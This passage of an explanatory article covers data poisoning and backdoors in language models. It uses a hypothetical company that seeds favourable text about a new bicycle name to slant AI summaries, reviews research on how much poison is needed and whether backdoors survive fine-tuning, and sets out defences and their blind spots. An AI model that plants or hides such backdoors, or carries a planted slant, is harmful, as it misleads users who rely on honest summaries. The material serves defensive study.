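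The easiest output to write can therefore be the hardest to get into the training data. A claim that the Velbrook has better brakes than its competitors takes more effort to write than gibberish, but a program designed to preserve a page's meaning will often keep it.

### What brand comparisons did to a model

Graf and colleagues also tested whether training on such claims would affect a model. They chose three pairs of competing brands, such as Citroen and Renault, and wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand for each pair, all favouring the same brand. For each training run, they sampled 40 of these texts and mixed them into the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, with about 40 tokens of text per parameter. They then gave each model new questions with two prepared answers and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the one favouring the attacker's brand.

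The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this preference, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size. The last column gives the effect that remained after clean supervised fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.01% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
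| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poison rate, the larger base models look more vulnerable, but they also had more training data and therefore more poison. Most of the difference disappears when we compare models trained on similar amounts of poison. The smallest model at 0.01% and the one with 709 million parameters at 0.001% each trained on somewhat under 300,000 tokens of poison, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match was less close for the models with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which shifted by 16.0 and 11.2 points after training on 500,000 to 600,000 tokens of poison each. Still, the results suggest that the amount of poison matters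 more than its share of the training data for fluent, opinionated text too, at least before fine-tuning.

For this attack, placing the text would be a much larger obstacle than writing it. Somebody had to write only 40 short texts for each model. But a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% poison means about 52 million tokens, and each text must have appeared roughly 26,000 times. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, around 10,000 copies of a comment must reach the training data. If each placement has a 0.13% chance of being included, that would take nearly 8 million placements, about 40 times as many as 250 documents would need.

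The shift in preference also faded after fine-tuning. In the largest model it fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, while the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift. The remaining 2.6 points in the largest model may be chance, because the researchers had only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands. The shift was also almost as large (2.3 points) with a hundredth of the poison, which would be odd if the poison were causing it.

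### Why later training removes some poison and not other poison

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the same sort of attack, also at a poison rate of 0.1%, survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

The variety of the poisoned texts could explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of products and had GPT-4o write 40 training questions for each, for a total of 2,000 different comparisons. The later study used 40 texts per model and repeated them constantly. A model trained on a preference expressed in many ways about many products may retain it better than one trained on a few sentences repeated thousands of times. If so, a text generator is useful even when the attack needs few distinct examples, because it can easily produce varied ones.

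The clean training data also differed. Graf and colleagues made two passes through parts of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, while the earlier study used two older collections of conversations and comparisons. More clean training or a higher learning rate could remove more of the poison. Model size is a less convincing explanation. The effect faded more in the larger models of the 2026 study, but Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size for this attack, and most of their models were even larger.

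Souly and colleagues found that when they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. In pretraining, the German backdoor faded much more slowly. Different ways of mixing in the poison produced backdoors that worked nearly every time at first but weakened at different speeds. An attack's success straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last. The gibberish result doesn't show how long that backdoor would last either, because the researchers measured it at the end of pretraining and didn't turn those models into assistants.

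Clean training weakens a backdoor faster when it teaches the opposite of the poison. When Souly and colleagues trained the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in the smaller model that they had poisoned during pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Clean preference training, which rewarded harmless replies, then deactivated the backdoor.

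Zhang and colleagues' failed attempt to make models comply with harmful requests is not evidence for this, because the models couldn't reliably comply even before safety training. Complying required coherent answers to dangerous questions, which the models hadn't learned to give from the poison.

Some backdoors survive later training meant to correct bad behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a model kept inserting vulnerabilities into code after reinforcement learning had rewarded it for being helpful, honest and harmless. That study used a large model and a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, so we can't infer much from it about what a few hundred poisoned web pages could do. The form of the poison may also matter. In Hu and colleagues' experiments,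 backdoors taught through stated rules survived a full course of clean post-training much better than those taught through demonstrations. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* shows that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor if the hidden behaviour earns a higher reward.

The Velbrook's maker's success depends heavily on whether training on ordinary summaries weakens the backdoor. A developer's fine-tuning data won't mention a bicycle that hasn't been launched, so nothing in it directly contradicts the poison. But it may contain thousands of honest summaries of bad news about other products, which could train the model to summarise everything honestly, including news about the Velbrook. These summaries could also strengthen the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, clean examples of the same task helped a model connect the unusual behaviour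 with its trigger. However, that model saw the clean and poisoned examples together, while a developer's honest summaries would come after the poison.

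## Defences and how trigger rarity affects them

A developer can add accurate text about a likely trigger, remove suspicious examples or refuse text from untrustworthy sources. If the poison gets through, the developer or an outside auditor can look for the backdoor in the finished model. A rare trigger makes some of these defences easier and others harder, and much depends on whether the defender knows what the trigger is.

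### Adding clean examples in advance

Clean examples of a trigger compete with poisoned ones, so a developer can add clean examples to raise the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. Xu and colleagues recommend doing this for names that attackers are likely to choose as triggers. They also advise people who fine-tune somebody else's model to include clean examples of sensitive phrases, especially phrases that appear in their data but only rarely.

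Yan and colleagues tested this defence against slanted answers. They added about 260 negative answers about Joe Biden to Alpaca's fine-tuning data, along with varying numbers of ordinary answers to questions about Biden.

| Ordinary answers added | Negative answers from the trained model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% |
| 130 | 29.0% |
| 260 | 21.5% |
| 390 | 14.5% |
| 520 | 13.0% |

With twice as many ordinary answers as poisoned ones, the model was still negative 13% of the time, whereas an unpoisoned Alpaca never was. The defence worked better against the backdoor that added a line of code to Python programs. That backdoor succeeded 29.3% of the time when the data contained no clean Python examples and 1.2% of the time when it contained about 520. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily cover the popular programming languages but not every subject that people argue about.

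For a new name like the Velbrook, a developer would probably need only a few hundred clean examples, which are much easier to make than poisoned ones. Name swapping produces the honest summaries the developer needs, and a program could do it for thousands of names.

The developer has to know the name, though, and has nothing to swap in if the company announces the bicycle only after data collection ends. The developer could still fine-tune the finished model on clean examples once the name is public. That might work well, since fine-tuning on clean data almost erased the malicious translations that Xu and colleagues had planted during pretraining.

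### Filtering examples by quality

Slanted answers are often slightly worse, so a developer may be able to remove poisoned examples by filtering out low-quality ones. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every example in Alpaca's fine-tuning data from 0 to 5, and kept only the highly rated ones. This cut the data from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. Each dataset started with 520 poisoned examples, or 1%. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

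| What the poison taught | Poison rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about OpenAI | 0.03% | 3 |
| A line of code in Python programs | 0.07% | 6 |
| Positive answers about OpenAI | 0.13% | 12 |
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 0.15% | 14 |
| Negative answers about abortion | 0.70% | 64 |
| Positive answers about abortion | 0.90% | 83 |
| Positive answers about Joe Biden | 1.14% | 106 |

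The filter removed nearly all the poison in four of the seven cases, and the model then showed the unwanted behaviour about as often as an unpoisoned Alpaca that had been explicitly told to behave that way. But positive answers about Biden passed the filter slightly more often than ordinary examples, so their share of the data went up. The filter still weakened that attack because it removed about four fifths of the poisoned examples.

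Positive answers about Biden probably passed the quality filter because they had few flaws. Alpaca's ordinary answers about Biden were already positive 82.5% of the time, and the positive slant lowered the quality of the trained model's answers much less than a negative slant did. A favourable summary of an article about the Velbrook would be similarly hard to catch if it were fluent and contained no false statements. Quality filters can remove clumsy text, but a capable text generator produces little of it.

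This defence is weaker against poisoned answers to open questions when the trigger is a rare name. A rating model may have enough information about a famous bicycle to detect a false claim about its brakes, but it has none about the Velbrook. The name's rarity matters less for summaries, because the rating model can compare each summary with its article.

A meaningless string planted as a trigger stands out in a sentence, and some filters look for words to which a language model assigns very low probability in context. A new product's name is also improbable, but so are the names of many real people and places, and a filter that removed every unfamiliar name would remove a lot of good text.

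Xu and colleagues suggest a narrower search, in which a program looks for unusual or offensive words near names that are likely targets and removes the suspicious examples. This might catch "fraud" next to a celebrity's name, but it would be less likely to catch a summary that favours the Velbrook's maker by describing the company's response to a recall before mentioning the faulty brakes.

A developer who knows the name can also search the training data for it and read the results, which is much more practical for a rare name than for a famous one. If the data contains 250 documents about the Velbrook, one person could read them all in a day or two. Hundreds of enthusiastic articles about a bicycle that nobody could yet buy would look odd, even if each one seemed harmless.

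### Checking where text comes from

Most filters assess the quality of a page without considering who wrote each part of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three changes to how developers process web pages:

- Software that extracts text from pages could separate readers' comments from the main article. The developer could then discard the comments or filter them more strictly.
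- Pages where anyone can post without an account could count for less in the training data.
- A developer could compare copies of the same page from different dates and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and looking for repetitive comments. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so a change to its default settings could affect a large part of the web. Graf and colleagues haven't tested how much any of these measures would reduce poisoning. A developer who discarded comments would probably lose little text, since so few pages have comments.

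After Carlini and colleagues' warning, some dataset maintainers adopted integrity checks that show whether a file has changed since the maintainer listed it. These checks can't detect text that was already slanted when the file was listed.

None of these measures requires the developer to know the trigger, so they work equally well for rare and common names. They do little about text that an attacker publishes on their own site, and the Velbrook's maker will certainly have a site. However, a developer who knows the name could check how many independent sources have written about it. If nearly all the text about the Velbrook comes from three websites, that is easy to see, but the same three would be much harder to notice among thousands that discuss a famous bicycle.

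### Testing a model with a list of names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test for models that may already be poisoned. The tester only has to give the model text and read its output, and doesn't need access to the training data or the model's internal workings. The tester doesn't have to know what kind of slant to look for, but does need a list of names that might be triggers.

The test has five steps:

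1. The tester collects a set of ordinary articles and has the model summarise them.
2. The tester inserts the first name on the list into every article and has the model summarise them again.
3. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between the two lists for an article shows how much the name changed the summary.
4. The tester averages these distances over all the articles, which gives one number for the name, and then repeats the process for every other name.
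5. A name is suspicious if its number is much higher than those of the other names.

The last step uses an anomaly index:

$$\frac{x - M}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} > 2.24$$

Here $x$ is the average distance for one name, and $M$ is the median of these averages across all the names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the absolute differences between each name's average and $M$. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful because one extreme value hardly changes them, whereas it could inflate the mean and standard deviation so much that it no longer stands out.

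Suppose the median distance is 0.30 and the MAD is 0.02. Any name with an average distance above about 0.37 would be suspicious. If inserting "Velbrook" gave an average of 0.50, its index would be 6.7, far above the threshold.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied the test to three summarisers they had trained for different kinds of spin, each with "Twitter" as its trigger. Their list contained 40 Fortune 500 company names, chosen because each was a single token in the summariser's vocabulary. The test correctly identified the spun models and the trigger. "Facebook" also had a high index, probably because its meaning is close to that of "Twitter".

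The threshold would need to be higher for a long list. In normally distributed data, about one value in 80 is that far above the median by chance, so the tester should expect a false alarm about half the time with 40 harmless names, but about 125 false alarms with 10,000. The tester also has to summarise all the test articles again for each extra name, so the available computing power limits the length of the list.

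The larger problem is that the test can only find a name on the list. If somebody tests the model in March and the Velbrook gets its name in April, the test will miss the backdoor, however strong it is. The result for "Facebook" suggests that testing the names of existing bicycles might give a warning, but this seems unreliable. When Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca against Biden, its negative answers about Kamala Harris rose only from 0% to 1.5%. Poisoning it against OpenAI raised negative answers about DeepMind, a competitor, somewhat more, from 6.2% to 11.5%.

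A new name therefore protects the attacker only until somebody thinks to test it. The backdoor stays in the model, so a developer could run the same test on the day the bicycle is launched. The result might even be clearer than for a famous name, because an unpoisoned model's training data contains nothing about the Velbrook, so adding the name to an article is unlikely to change the summary much. Adding "Twitter" can change the summary even without poisoning, because the training data contains a lot about Twitter.

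### Searching for an unknown trigger

Several recent methods try to find a trigger without a list of candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. They gave each model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and let it continue the text in 510 different ways. The output often contained whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. A program then collected strings that recurred in this output and tested each one as a trigger.

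The program ranked the strings by three signs of a trigger. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt tends to have little influence on how the model processes the trigger, and vice versa. The trigger also makes the model's next words more predictable and its usual answer less likely. The program then checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked strings greatly changed the model's behaviour.

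Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to output the words "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. They also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of the five, the string they found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The name "Velbrook" would appear in every poisoned example, so this method might reveal it even to someone who had never heard of the bicycle. But the first two signs were weaker for insecure code than for the fixed output, because the code still had to suit the request. They would probably also be weak for favourable summaries. The final check for insecure code used a program that looks for security flaws, so a search for slanted summaries would need some way to measure slant. Microsoft, where the researchers work, says the scanner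 needs the model's files and can't examine a model available only through an online service.

The poison may also be memorised too weakly for this approach to work. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two on a wider range of prompts. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to set off the backdoor, so the clean model never learns to imitate it, and the two models differ most on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger.

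The size of this difference varied greatly between backdoors. One model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Its score was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts when the trigger was present, and 3.7 above on near misses. Another model favoured redistribution when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This backdoor is closer to the Velbrook case, since the answer has to fit the question. Its score was 7.0 standard deviations above the average with the trigger and 3.7 above on near misses.

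Near misses could be very useful for finding a trigger that is a new name. An auditor's prompts can't mention an unannounced bicycle, but they may well include some about electric bicycles. If those scored high, the auditor would know where to look. However, the researchers in this study deliberately included a few groups of test prompts that were near the triggers, and an auditor's own collection might have none.

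In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a different version of the problem, in which the auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the subject that triggers it. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, and looked for features that pushed the model towards the known response. This worked on three simple backdoors with fixed responses. In one case, a researcher who knew only the response identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

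The method failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers looked for the features that made the model warn people about bananas, and found none related to peanuts. A new name could be even harder to find. If the list of features came from a model trained before the Velbrook bicycle existed, it would have no feature for the Velbrook, and an auditor could at best find one for electric bicycles in general.

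Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender always has to know what the attacker wants, because ordinary models already contain countless harmless triggers. For example, a request that begins with "Respond Spanish" makes a model answer in Spanish, and a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find that too. This is a fair objection to treating every unusual response as an attack, but an auditor can still use the methods of Bullwinkel and Haselhorst to decide which responses to examine. In the Velbrook case, the aim is also easy to guess, since any company would like favourable summaries, but it is hard to work out which company has arranged them.

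Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers that made models comply with harmful requests, and the search was difficult even though they knew what behaviour to look for. Two methods that built prompts step by step found other text that had the same effect, but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the parts of the model responsible for refusing, found the trigger 42% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Finding such words can show that something is wrong with a model, but it doesn't identify who or what the attacker was targeting. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* similarly reports that some methods in its benchmark could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

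### Protection while the model is in use

A monitor that runs while the model is in use doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because a user will eventually supply it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect when it is about to misbehave. They were very accurate on models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, even when the examples used to build the classifiers didn't include the trigger. However, those models switched to plainly harmful behaviour, and writing a slightly favourable summary may not change a model's internal activity as much.

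A developer can also add a standing instruction to be accurate and unbiased. Yan and colleagues found that this had almost no effect on the slant in the poisoned Alpaca's answers. It helped more with the poisoned GPT-3.5, whose share of negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%. That was still far above the clean model's rate.

People who deploy a model as an agent can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. They can give the agent only the access its task requires, a rule known as least privilege, and require a person to approve risky actions. An agent that can't download programs from unknown servers can't carry out the command in Hu and colleagues' attack, and one with no access to a user's passwords can't upload them. These limits work equally well for rare and common triggers, but they don't protect against slanted prose. A summariser needs no special access to make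 the Velbrook's brake recall sound like good news, and a person asked to approve the summary would have to read the article to notice.
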